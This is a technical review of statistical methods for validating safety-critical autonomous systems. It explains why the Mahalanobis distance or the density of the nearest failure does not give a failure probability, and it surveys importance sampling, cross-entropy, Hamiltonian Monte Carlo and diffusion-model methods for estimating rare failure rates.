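Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) tested the distance on more data in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. They trained a neural network to imitate a slow simulator of reactor accidents. The network predicts ten quantities, including pressures, temperatures and water levels, over a 72-hour accident. It uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones, so errors can build up.

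To decide when to trust a prediction, they fitted a mean and covariance matrix to 2.9 million states from 9,900 simulated accidents. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance of each predicted state and averaged it over the whole prediction. They accepted the prediction if the average was below a cutoff and otherwise sent the case to the full simulator.

The distance identified gross failures well, with an AUC of 0.895. Jeong and colleagues counted a prediction as a gross failure if its squared error was larger than that of a constant equal to each quantity's average. A cutoff on the distance accepted 202 of the 550 test accidents, and none of the 18 gross failures were among them. The other 348 accidents required a full simulation. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate among accepted cases is 1.47%, but Jeong and colleagues call this nominal because they chose the cutoff after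 comparing several on the same accidents.

The distance was much worse at detecting errors in the temperature at the reactor core's exit. A prediction violated this check if its peak temperature was off by more than 100 kelvin, if it was wrong about whether the temperature passed 1,477 kelvin, or if it was off by more than an hour about when that happened. The AUC for detecting these violations was only 0.579. Across four trained versions of the network, between 8 and 26 of the roughly 200 accepted predictions violated the check. Conversely, the prediction with the largest overall error had an average distance of 6.25, far above the cutoff, but its peak temperature was off by only 39 kelvin.

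Jeong and colleagues warn that a small distance cannot rule out a large error, for two reasons. First, every state in a wrong prediction may be close to the training data. This can happen if the core overheats and the network predicts an accident in which it stays cool. Second, averaging the distance over time can hide short periods when it is large. Each of their predictions has 279 steps of 15 minutes. Suppose the distance is 2 for 270 steps and 8 for the other 9, a period of more than two hours. The average is 2.19, just below the cutoff of 2.25, so the rule accepts the prediction.

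Taking the maximum distance instead of the average does not necessarily help. When Jeong and colleagues measured distances along the true trajectories, the average had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the prediction error, and the maximum 0.49. For an earlier version of the network, the distance to the nearest training states, which does not assume a Gaussian distribution, had a correlation of 0.79 with the error, compared with 0.70 for the Mahalanobis distance.

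Every state in Jeong and colleagues' data comes from a simulated accident in which the reactor loses its component cooling water. A small distance means the state is typical of that accident, which a working reactor should almost never experience. The researchers say that their score is not a calibrated failure probability.

### Unfamiliar inputs and rare inputs

In all of these studies, the distance measures how unfamiliar an input is to a data set and, if it uses features, to one network. Let $q(\mathbf{x})$ be the density of inputs in the recordings and $p(\mathbf{x})$ their density in operation. Then

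$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \log q(\mathbf{x}) + \log\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})} .$$

A distance fitted to the recordings can at best describe the first term. The last term is zero only if the engineers sampled inputs in the same proportions as they occur in use. Engineers often have good reasons to sample differently. For example, a training set with as many night scenes as day scenes helps a network learn to drive at night, even if the cars will mostly drive by day.

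For example, suppose one feature measures brightness. It averages 1 by day and −1 at night, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case. Half of the recordings were made at night, but only 10% of driving will happen at night. One failure occurs in a typical night scene, at −1, and another in a day scene slightly brighter than average, at 1.2.

| | Night failure | Day failure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recordings | 0.89 | 1.07 |
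| Distance after reweighting to 10% night | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Density in operation | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The distance computed from the recordings ranks the night failure as more likely, although the day failure has about eight times the density in operation. Counting each night recording 0.2 times and each day recording 1.8 times when computing the mean and variance gives the right order here. A tester can do this only for conditions whose true proportions are known. Ho and colleagues filmed all their videos between 9 July and 8 August 2025, so they had no recordings of gauges in winter light to reweight.

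If engineers add a surprising kind of input to the training data, retrain the network and refit the Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance of such inputs falls. They then look more likely, although they occur on the road as often as before.

Using a network's features adds another source of error, because features discard information. For example, suppose an input follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature is the input's hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1. Inputs of 3 and 10 then produce feature values of 0.995 and 1.000. Both have a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.6, even though the input's probability density at 3 is nearly $6\times10^{19}$ times its density at 10.

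When the normal recordings come from real cameras, simulated images are harder to compare with them because rendering can shift the features of every simulated image. Even if the shift is the same for all of them, it can change the ranking of failures by distance. Suppose that, in whitened features, failure A is at (3, 0) and failure B is at (0, 2), so B is nearer to normal. If rendering moves both by (−2, 2), they land at (1, 2) and (−2, 4), with distances of 2.2 and 4.5, and A is now nearer.

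Good detection results are little evidence that distance ranks unusual inputs by likelihood. Suppose glare blinds the camera in one image in 100 and has a distance of 12, while an overturned lorry appears in one image in a million and has a distance of 8. A detector with a threshold of 5 flags both and, if it flags no normal images, gets a perfect score. Swapping the two distances would not change the score, because measures such as AUC compare unusual inputs only with normal ones. Yet a tester who treats a smaller distance as a sign of higher likelihood would rank the lorry as more likely than the glare, although glare is 10,000 times as common.

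If the recordings were sampled from real operation, the tester can count the share of held-out recordings that lie at least as far from the mean as the failure does. This gives a direct estimate of how often such inputs occur, without assuming a Gaussian distribution. The estimate is coarse when there are few recordings. An ordinary new run has a 1 in 46 chance of scoring higher than all 45 calibration runs, so a calibration set as small as the one in the gauge study cannot distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs from one that happens once in a million. Like a chi-squared tail probability, the share is only an upper limit on the failure's frequency, because it includes harmless inputs.

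## Why the nearest failure need not be the most probable kind

Suppose the tester has the right Gaussian and has whitened the disturbances, so that the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the origin. Even if the search has found the nearest failure, the tester can't calculate the probability of failure from that distance without knowing the shape of the failure region.

### The reliability index

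Structural engineers have studied this problem for decades because they need to know how likely a bridge or column is to fail when its strength, dimensions and load are uncertain. They whiten these quantities and look for the failure nearest the origin, called the *design point*. Its distance from the origin is the *reliability index*, β. Under a Gaussian distribution, the design point is the most likely failure and β is its Mahalanobis distance.

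Hasofer and Lind introduced this index in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). Engineers had previously divided the average safety margin by its standard deviation, but the result depended on how they wrote the margin. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whenever a disturbance $z$ reaches 3. The margin $g = 3 - z$ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the older index is 3. The margin $g^3$ always has the same sign as $g$, but its index is 1 under the usual linear approximation at the mean. The distance to the nearest failure is 3 for both margins because it depends only on which disturbances cause a failure.

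The distance gives the exact probability if the boundary of the failure region is flat. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be a vector of length 1 that points from the mean straight at the boundary, so the system fails whenever $\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{z} \ge \beta$. The sum $\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$ combines independent Gaussians with weights whose squares add up to 1, so it is itself a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Therefore

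$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{z} \ge \beta) = \Phi(-\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian.

For example, let $z_1$ be a pedestrian's acceleration and $z_2$ a sensor error, and suppose the car crashes whenever $0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2 \ge 3$. The nearest failure is (1.8, 2.4), at a distance of 3, and the probability of a crash is $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.00135. Adding 298 disturbances that don't affect whether the car crashes would change neither the distance nor the probability.

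The *first-order reliability method* applies this formula to any boundary. It finds the nearest failure, replaces the boundary with its tangent plane at that point, and estimates the failure probability as $\Phi(-\beta)$. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, compared the index with exact answers in test cases and found it extremely accurate.

### Correcting for a curved boundary

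If the boundary curves, the plane puts some safe disturbances on the failing side, or some failures on the safe side. *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions* (Adhikari, 2005) reviews the standard correction, which Breitung derived in 1984.

Let $u$ measure distance along the line from the mean to the nearest failure, and let $v_1, \dots, v_{d-1}$ measure distance in the directions at right angles to it. Near the design point, with the sideways axes chosen to line up with the curvature, the failure region is approximately

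$$u \;\ge\; \beta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d-1}\kappa_j v_j^2 .$$

The number $\kappa_j$ is the curvature in direction $j$, and it is positive where the boundary bends away from the mean. For given values of $v_j$, the chance of failure is the Gaussian tail beyond the right-hand side. Moving a threshold from β to $\beta+\delta$ reduces that tail by a factor of roughly $e^{-\beta\delta}$, so each sideways direction contributes a factor of $e^{-\beta\kappa_j v_j^2/2}$. Averaging this factor over a standard Gaussian $v_j$ gives $(1+\beta\kappa_j)^{-1/2}$, and the corrected probability is

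$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \Phi(-\beta)\prod_{j=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta\kappa_j}} .$$

With two disturbances, there is only one sideways direction, and so one curvature. For β = 3 and a curvature of 1, the formula halves the flat-boundary probability to 0.00067, and direct integration gives 0.00064. If the boundary instead bends towards the mean, with a curvature of −0.25, the formula doubles the flat-boundary probability to 0.0027, and direct integration gives 0.0025. The nearest failure is at a distance of 3 in both cases, but the second failure region is about four times as probable as the first.

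A factor of four rarely matters when a tester ranks failures whose densities differ by factors of thousands. Much larger errors occur when the failure region is tiny or there are many disturbances.

### Small regions and repeated chances

Suppose a bug in the driving software causes a crash only when two whitened disturbances fall inside a disc of radius 0.02, centred at a distance of 3 from the mean. In a second failure mode, the car crashes whenever one disturbance exceeds 4 in a particular direction, regardless of the other's value, so the failure region is a half-plane.

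| | Small disc | Half-plane |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest failure | 2.98 | 4 |
| Density at the nearest failure | 0.0019 | 0.000053 |
| Probability | 2.2 in a million | 32 in a million |

An AST search would return a point in the disc, because the density there is about 35 times the highest density in the half-plane. However, the half-plane causes about 14 times as many crashes as the disc. The disc's probability is roughly its density multiplied by its area, and that area is only 0.0013, while the half-plane is unbounded.

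Narrow regions become much less probable as more disturbances have to take precise values. If the bug required the same precision in four more disturbances, the disc would become a six-dimensional ball of the same radius. The bug's probability would then fall to about $1.5\times10^{-14}$, although the distance to the centre would still be 3.

A failure's probability also depends on how many chances it has to occur. Suppose an error of 3 standard deviations in one sensor reading causes a crash, but only at the exact step when the car decides whether to brake. Suppose an error of 4 causes a crash at any of the run's 50 steps. The first failure has a distance of 3 and a probability of 0.00135. The second has a distance of 4, but with 50 independent chances its probability is about 0.0016. The best-scoring trajectory for the second failure contains one large error at one step, and its distance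 is 4 whether the same error would cause a crash at 49 other steps or at none.

### The same distance with more disturbances

A flat boundary at a distance of 4 has a failure probability of 0.003% in any number of dimensions. Suppose instead that the car's tracker loses the pedestrian whenever the combined size of ten sensor errors exceeds 4, in any direction. The chi-squared distribution then gives a failure probability of about 10%, which is more than 3,000 times as high.

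Even if the tracker tolerated a combined error of 6, its failure probability would be 0.008%, which is still higher than that of the flat boundary at a distance of 4. The curvature correction fails for the spherical boundary, which has a curvature of $-1/\beta$ in every direction, so $1+\beta\kappa_j$ is zero and the formula gives infinity.

Adhikari credits Fiessler and colleagues with using the chi-squared distribution in 1979 to show how much the probability can vary at a fixed reliability index. His own paper deals with boundaries that look almost flat but curve slightly in a great many directions. The sideways terms then add up to something close to a Gaussian, and the failure probability approaches $\Phi(-\beta_1)$, with

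$$\beta_1 = \frac{\beta + \tfrac12\sum_j \kappa_j}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac12\sum_j\kappa_j^2}} .$$

A 50-step crosswalk run with six disturbances per step has 300 components, and so 299 sideways directions. Suppose the nearest failure is at a distance of 3 and the boundary has a curvature of 0.02 in every sideways direction. This is the curvature of a circle with a radius of 50 standard deviations, so the boundary would look flat in any plot of the area near the design point.

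| Shape of the boundary | Curvature in each direction | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bends away from the mean | 0.02 | about 3 in a billion |
| Flat | 0 | 1 in 740 |
| Bends towards the mean | −0.02 | about 1 in 2 |

The nearest failure is the same point, with the same density, in all three rows. The probabilities differ because an ordinary run deviates somewhat in every sideways direction. The squares of 299 standard Gaussians add up to about 299, so the boundary shifts by about ½ × 0.02 × 299, or 3, where ordinary runs occur. A crash therefore needs a push of about 6 in the first row and about 0 in the last.

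Breitung's formula describes the boundary near the design point, and few runs fall there. In the first row the formula gives a probability more than 70 times too high, and in the last row it gives 14, though a probability can't exceed 1. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) warns that the region around the nearest failure may not contribute most of the probability when the number of variables is very large. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) reports more generally that procedures that work well in low dimensions may become impractical in high ones.

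### Where ordinary runs lie

The squared distance of a 300-component run averages 300, so a typical run is about $\sqrt{300}$, or 17.3, from the mean. About 99% of runs have distances between 15.5 and 19.2. If the most likely failure is at a distance of 10, fewer than one run in $10^{28}$ would be closer to the mean.

The density is highest at the mean, but the chance of landing at a given distance from the mean is the density there multiplied by the amount of space at that distance. In two dimensions, a thin ring twice as far out is twice as long. In 300 dimensions, a thin shell twice as far out has $2^{299}$ times the volume, or about $10^{90}$. Moving from a distance of 8 to 16 lowers the density by a factor of only about $10^{42}$, far less than the gain in volume. The density falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in volume only beyond a distance of about 17.

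*Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes random samples in high dimensions as lying in a very thin shell and concentrating near an "equatorial slab". They concentrate there because a sample usually has only a small component in any one chosen direction. If the failure boundary is flat, the component perpendicular to it determines whether a run fails, and the sample's total distance from the mean is almost irrelevant.

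With the flat boundary at 3, a tester who looked only at the total distance could not tell a failing run from a normal one. One run in 740 fails. In a failing run, the component towards the boundary averages 3.28. *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) gives the formula for this average in the flat case. The other 299 components vary as usual, so the total distance of a failing run is about 17.6, compared with 17.3 for a normal run.

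The most likely failure, at a distance of 3, involves only the push towards the failure boundary. It is useful for debugging, but a failure in service is unlikely to look like it.

Broccardo and Royset make a related point about severity. The design point lies on the edge of the failure region, so it describes the onset of failure but not the region's interior. At a crosswalk, the most likely failure may be a collision in which the car barely touches the pedestrian. Broccardo and Royset propose adding a *mean failure point*, which represents the average severity once a failure has occurred. Two systems with equal distances and equal failure probabilities can differ considerably in average severity.

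### Densities depend on the scale

Changing metres to feet does not affect the order of the densities, but a nonlinear change of scale can reverse it.

Let $x$ be a driver's reaction time divided by the median, and suppose $\log x$ follows a standard Gaussian. One failure occurs at $x = 0.5$, where an unusually quick driver swerves into the path of the car under test. Another occurs at $x = 1.5$, where a slow driver brakes too late.

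| | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density per unit of $x$ | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Density per unit of $\log x$ | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The quick driver's failure has 2.6 times the density of the slow driver's if the tester records reaction times, but the slow driver's has the higher density if the tester records their logarithms. Both rankings follow from the same probability model. They differ because an interval of 0.01 in $x$ covers 0.02 on the logarithmic scale near 0.5 but less than 0.007 near 1.5, which raises the density in $x$ at the lower value relative to the higher one.

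The probability of a whole region does not change with the scale. If all reaction times below 0.5 cause the first crash and all those above 1.5 cause the second, the crashes have probabilities of 24% and 34%, however the tester records the times.

An extreme choice of scale removes the ranking of failures. A tester can record any continuous input as a percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the tester does this for every independent disturbance, all disturbance trajectories have a density of exactly 1, so there is no most-likely failure. The change of scale does not affect the system, the disturbances or the probability of each failure mode.

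Structural engineers avoid the ambiguity by agreeing on a scale. Broccardo and Royset define the design point in the transformed space, where every input is a standard Gaussian, so an engineer who starts from reaction times and one who starts from their logarithms find the same nearest failure. The Mahalanobis distance with a Gaussian model fixes the scale in the same way, which is an advantage over reporting the density in the simulator's units. A shared scale makes the answer reproducible, but it doesn't turn a density into a probability, and the disc and the half-plane would still be ranked in the wrong order.

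### What the most-likely failure bounds

Koren and colleagues claim that the likelihood of the most-likely failure bounds that of all others. This is true by definition for single trajectories, since if $\mathbf{x}^*$ is the most-likely failure, then $p(\mathbf{x}) \le p(\mathbf{x}^*)$ for every $\mathbf{x}$ in the failure region $F$.

To get a bound on the probability of failure, the tester has to integrate both sides over the region:

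$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_F p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} \;\le\; p(\mathbf{x}^*)\times \text{volume}(F) .$$

For a half-plane the volume is infinite, so the inequality is useless. Limits on the disturbances make the volume finite, but the inequality remains nearly useless. The AST Toolbox tutorial's limits allow a volume of $2^2 \times 6^4 = 5{,}184$ per step, in units of the six disturbances. With the toolbox variances and 50 steps, the right-hand side can be as large as $e^{555 - M^2/2}$, where $M$ is the distance of the most-likely failure. That value stays above 1 until $M$ passes 33, almost twice the distance of an ordinary run.

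The chi-squared tail gives a much better upper limit on the probability of failure. For a nearest failure at a distance of 20, it is about one in 10,000, while the limit from the density is about $10^{154}$. At distances below about 17, however, the chi-squared limit is close to 1. The smallest distance alone cannot give a tighter limit, because a system that fails everywhere beyond that distance has a failure probability equal to the limit. It also cannot give a lower limit above zero, because the failure region could be a tiny ball around the nearest point.

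Knowing something about the failure region's shape narrows this range. A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the failure region is convex, all of it lies beyond the plane that touches its boundary at the nearest point, so $\Phi(-\beta)$ is an upper limit on its probability. If the safe region is convex instead, every point beyond that plane is a failure, so $\Phi(-\beta)$ is a lower limit.

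A tester can partly check for convexity by averaging pairs of failures, step by step, and running the averages in the simulator. If an average is safe, the failure region is not convex and the upper limit does not apply. Finding no such pair makes convexity more plausible but doesn't prove it.

A bound on single trajectories also does not rank failure modes by probability. The half-plane at distance 4 accounts for more crashes than the disc at distance 3, although every point in the half-plane has a lower density.

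### The objection from Lipkis and Agogino

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, make the most direct criticism of scoring failures this way. They say that AST can't generate valid failure probabilities and that the density of a failure is "not a meaningful quantity in either absolute or relative terms". One reason is that the density at a single point does not reflect the shape of the failure mode around it. The other is that the failures AST returns are not related in a way that would let a tester add up the probability of similar ones. They also warn that people can easily mistake a very small density for a very small risk.

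Their test problem supports the first half of the claim. A small aircraft approaches a runway in gusty wind. It starts with a random sideways offset with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each of ten gusts moves it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. The landing fails if the aircraft ends up more than 1 unit from the centre line, which happens with a probability of about $4.0\times10^{-13}$.

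The most likely failure has a density of about 2.6 when the starting offset is included, more than a trillion times the probability of failure. If the tester measured lengths in units 100 times smaller, each of the 11 densities would fall by a factor of 100 and their product would be about $2.6\times10^{-22}$, a billion times smaller than the probability. The absolute value of the density is therefore meaningless as a measure of risk, as Lipkis and Agogino argue. The same is true of the $5.3\times10^{-18}$ that Lee and colleagues calculated for one aircraft failure.

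But the runway problem is also a case where the smallest distance works perfectly. The final position is a sum of 11 independent Gaussians, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 10\times0.03^2} = 0.138$. The boundary on each side is flat, at a distance of $1/0.138 = 7.25$. Failing to the left and failing to the right are equally likely, so

$$P_{\text{fail}} = 2\,\Phi(-7.25) \approx 4.0\times10^{-13}.$$

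The distance gives the right answer here because the shape of the region is known. Lipkis and Agogino chose such a simple system so that they could check their method, which resamples around the failures that AST finds, against an exact result.

Under one Gaussian, the ratio of two densities has a definite meaning, so the second half of their claim, that densities are meaningless even in relative terms, goes too far. The ratio is how much more often a disturbance falls within a tiny neighbourhood of one failure than within an equally small neighbourhood of the other, with size measured in standard deviations. If the ratio is 12, near-copies of the first failure occur 12 times as often as near-copies of the second. But testers usually want to compare failure modes of different sizes and shapes, and for that the ratio is misleading.

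### When the ranking survives

A smaller distance means a higher probability when the failure regions have similar shapes. This holds exactly for flat boundaries, because the failure probability is $\Phi(-\beta)$, which falls as β rises. It holds approximately for small regions of the same size and shape in whitened coordinates, because each region's probability is close to the density there multiplied by the same volume.

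A general rule also ranks some failure regions by probability without a formula for their shape. After whitening, a Gaussian is the same in every direction, so rotating a failure region around the mean does not change its probability. If some rotation would place failure region B entirely inside failure region A, then A is at least as probable as B. For example, a half-plane at distance 3 can be rotated to cover a half-plane at distance 4. No rotation makes the small disc and the half-plane at distance 4 fit one inside the other, so the rule does not rank them.

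Distances are also hard to compare when different numbers of dimensions matter to the failures, such as when one failure depends on a single sum of disturbances and another on the combined size of ten. The runway problem has 11 random numbers, but only their sum affects the landing, so it is really one-dimensional. Having few dimensions that matter may explain why *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* finds that the first-order method can work well in many engineering problems with many variables. The paper adds that the method gives no indication of its own accuracy.

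A failure region that is much nearer than another can be more probable even if the farther one extends in more directions, but the gap in distance needed grows with the number of dimensions. The table compares a flat boundary at distance 3 with the worst possible failure region at distance 6, where everything beyond that distance fails.

| Disturbances that matter | Flat boundary at 3 | Everything beyond 6 fails |
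|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135% | 0.0000015% |
| 6 | 0.135% | 0.00028% |
| 10 | 0.135% | 0.0084% |
| 20 | 0.135% | 1.5% |

With up to ten disturbances, a tester who knows that the nearer boundary is flat can safely rank it first, whatever the other region looks like, but with 20 this ranking may not hold. The nearer region also has to be large enough. With two disturbances, a disc centred at 3 with a radius of more than about 0.002 is more probable than any region beyond 6, so only an extremely narrow bug would change the order.

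These comparisons work well for failures that depend on one or two unusual events, such as a bad sensor reading or a pedestrian who stops suddenly. They are much less useful for a failure that builds up from many small disturbances over a whole run, because the failure boundary can then curve in hundreds of directions.

A few extra simulations can show whether the boundary is close to flat where ordinary runs occur. The tester draws a random run from the nominal distribution, removes its component in the direction of the most-likely failure, and then adds an increasing push in that direction until the system fails. In the 300-component examples, the push required is always 3 for the flat boundary, about 6 for the one that bends away from the mean, and almost zero for the one that bends towards it. If the push stays near β over about 20 random draws, the tester has some reason to treat $\Phi(-\beta)$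 as a rough estimate of the probability of that failure mode. If the push varies widely or settles at another value, the distance of the most-likely failure is a poor guide to how often that mode will occur.

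## Methods that estimate failure probability

When the shape of the failure region is unknown, a tester has to estimate the failure probability by simulation. The simplest way is to draw runs at random from the nominal distribution and count the failures. If a run fails with probability $P$, an estimate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about $100/P$ runs, or about 100 million for a failure that happens once in a million runs. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the number of runs grows as $1/P$ and can be demanding for very small probabilities.

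*Importance sampling* lowers the cost by drawing runs from another distribution, $q$, in which failures are common, and correcting for the difference:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_F p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} = \int_F \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,q(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} .$$

The tester gives each failing run the weight $p/q$, counts each safe run as zero, and takes the average. This works for any $q$ that can produce every failure the nominal distribution can produce, but a poor choice of $q$ can require more runs than plain random sampling.

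### Resampling around a failure

A failure found by AST shows where to centre $q$. Lipkis and Agogino turn this into a procedure, written here for disturbances with a mean of zero:

1. Take a failing disturbance trajectory $\mathbf{x}^*$ from the search.
2. At each step of a new run, draw a disturbance from the nominal distribution. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, add the disturbance that $\mathbf{x}^*$ has at that step.
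3. Simulate the run and record whether it fails.
4. Compute the run's weight,
$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_t)}{\varepsilon\,p(\mathbf{x}_t) + (1-\varepsilon)\,p(\mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{x}^*_t)} .$$
5. Repeat $N$ times, add up the weights of the failing runs and divide by $N$.

Suppose a system fails whenever a single standard Gaussian disturbance exceeds 4. The true probability is $3.17\times10^{-5}$, so a random run fails about once in 31,600 tries. Centre the samples at 4 and set $\varepsilon$ to zero for now. The weight is then

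$$w = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x} .$$

Four draws might be 3.4, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.7. The first two are safe and count as zero. The other two have weights of 0.000225 and 0.000020, so the average over all four is $6.1\times10^{-5}$, about twice the true value. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain random sampling.

Mixing in the nominal distribution with $\varepsilon=0.05$ raises the 450 to about 480, but it also limits the factor each step can contribute to the weight to $1/\varepsilon=20$. This limits how much one odd run can distort the average. The protection weakens in long runs because the factors multiply, so over ten steps the limit is $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion.

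Suppose the system also fails below −4, but the search missed that failure. The true probability doubles to $6.3\times10^{-5}$. Samples centred at 4 almost never land below −4, and even with 5% of samples drawn from the nominal distribution, this happens only once in about 630,000 runs. A tester who stops after 480 runs will almost certainly report about half of the true probability, with a small standard error that doesn't reflect the missed failure.

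Lipkis and Agogino warn that the estimate tends to be too low for this reason. If the search has found several failures, they choose one at random for each whole run and use the average of all the sampling densities in the weight. Choosing again at every step would mix pushes in opposite directions, which cancel out. They also suggest adding plain random runs, which give an upper limit on the failure probability even if none fails. With no failures in $n$ runs, the probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

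The tester can check the sampling centre by looking at the share of resampled runs that fail. With a flat boundary, about half fail. In the earlier 300-component example where the boundary bends away from the mean, only about one in 540 runs sampled around the nearest failure would fail, so the tester should move the centre further out.

### Landing in gusts, with numbers

Lipkis and Agogino tested their method on the runway problem, where the true failure probability is $4.02\times10^{-13}$. Plain random sampling would need about 2.5 trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure.

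They resampled a *failure policy* instead of a single failure. The policy is a neural network that takes the aircraft's current position and returns a likely gust that leads towards failure. One policy can cover failures where the aircraft drifts off either side. They trained it on 25,000 simulated landings, then resampled 10 million more with $\varepsilon=0.05$. The estimate was $3.25\times10^{-13}$, 19% below the true value, with a standard error of $1.38\times10^{-13}$.

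This is far fewer than trillions of runs, but the standard error is 42% of the estimate, so an interval of three standard errors either way includes zero. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate would take roughly 180 million landings.

The sampling of starting positions probably explains much of the error. The sampler shifted the gusts but drew the aircraft's starting offset from its nominal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the most likely failure, the aircraft starts 0.53 from the centre line and the gusts add the other 0.47. About half of the failure probability comes from starts at least that far out, which the nominal distribution produces about once in 7 million landings. Ten million landings would contain one or two such starts on average, and could easily contain none. If the sampler had also shifted the start towards the most likely failure on each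 side, about 840 landings would have been enough for a 10% error.

The problem is unusually easy because the boundary is flat and the aircraft does not correct its path. Lipkis and Agogino expect the estimate to be worse in longer runs, where a shifted nominal distribution matches the failures less well. They also found that an undertrained policy consistently gave estimates that were too low.

The normal error formula is unreliable when a few large weights dominate the average. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator whose error guarantees hold for a finite number of samples.

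### Letting the sampling distribution adapt

The *cross-entropy method* can start without a known failure. It simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failing, fits the proposal distribution $q$ to them, draws a new batch from $q$ and repeats until many runs fail. The estimates become less stable when there are several failure modes, according to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*.

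Recent work mostly tries to cover several modes at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of distributions and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-5}$, with an advantage over two older methods that grows as failures become rarer. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds $q$ from normalizing flows and trains its components to repel each other so that they don't all settle on the same failures. The method doesn't need gradients or previously found failures, but the evidence for it comes from engineering reliability problems, and it may perform differently on a full driving simulator.

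### Sampling the failures themselves

Another approach draws samples from the *failure distribution*, which is the nominal distribution restricted to runs that fail. The share of samples in each failure mode estimates the probability that a failure is of that kind. In the earlier comparison, about 94% of the samples would come from the half-plane at distance 4 and 6% from the small disc at distance 3, so the more likely failure mode would rank first, as a tester wants.

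Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The algorithm moves from one disturbance trajectory to the next by following the gradient of the log density, which lets it take long steps in spaces with many dimensions. It therefore has to differentiate through the simulator and the system under test. A sharp boundary between safe and failing runs has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a penalty that grows with the distance to failure, $\Delta$:

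$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{\Delta^2}{2\varepsilon} + \text{constant} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small variance, between 0.01 and 0.1 in most of the tests. A smaller value matches the true boundary better but makes the distribution harder to explore.

One of the three tests was the crosswalk, with the usual numbers stated as variances. Each method drew 20,000 samples. Collisions made up 78% of the Hamiltonian samples, 17% of those from a sampler without gradients, and 0.05% of those from plain random sampling. Some of the Hamiltonian samples combined sensor errors with sideways movement by the pedestrian, while the other two methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors.

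Only the 0.05% collision rate from random sampling reflects how dangerous the car is, because those runs came from the nominal distribution. There were 10 collisions in 20,000 runs, which gives a failure probability of about one in 2,000, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 4,200 to one in 1,100. Random sampling took 3 minutes and Hamiltonian sampling took 40. For this version of the crosswalk, the crudest method was therefore enough to estimate the failure probability. All ten collisions came from sensor errors, which is some evidence that they are the more common failure mode, though ten is a small sample.

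The Hamiltonian samples are weaker evidence on that question. Delecki and colleagues started 20 separate chains of 1,000 samples to cover different failure modes. Suppose one mode accounts for 99% of failures and another for 1%. If ten chains start in each mode and none moves to the other, half of the samples will come from the rare mode. The share of samples from each mode is a reliable estimate of its share of failures only if the chains move freely between modes.

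### Diffusion models

Testers can rarely compute gradients through commercial driving software. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need them. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. The model generates disturbance trajectories meant to end at a chosen distance from failure. These are simulated, and the model is retrained on those that came closest to failure. The target distance shrinks each round.

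They gave the method 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem. The largest problem, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, had 1,200 disturbance components. For a simulated lunar lander, estimating the reference failure probability of $5.6\times10^{-7}$ took 2 billion random runs and 520 days of computing time. They report that the diffusion model represented the range of failures better than the cross-entropy method or AST.

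Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to varying starting conditions in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. In their scenario, a car crosses a four-way intersection while another approaches from one of the four roads, and the disturbances are errors in the first car's measurements of the second. Coverage in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety among randomly found failures the generated ones capture.

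| Other car comes from | Random runs that fail | Cross-entropy samples that fail | Diffusion samples that fail | Diffusion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 0% | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| North | 0.076% | 1.30% | 0.48% | 0.90 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.78 |

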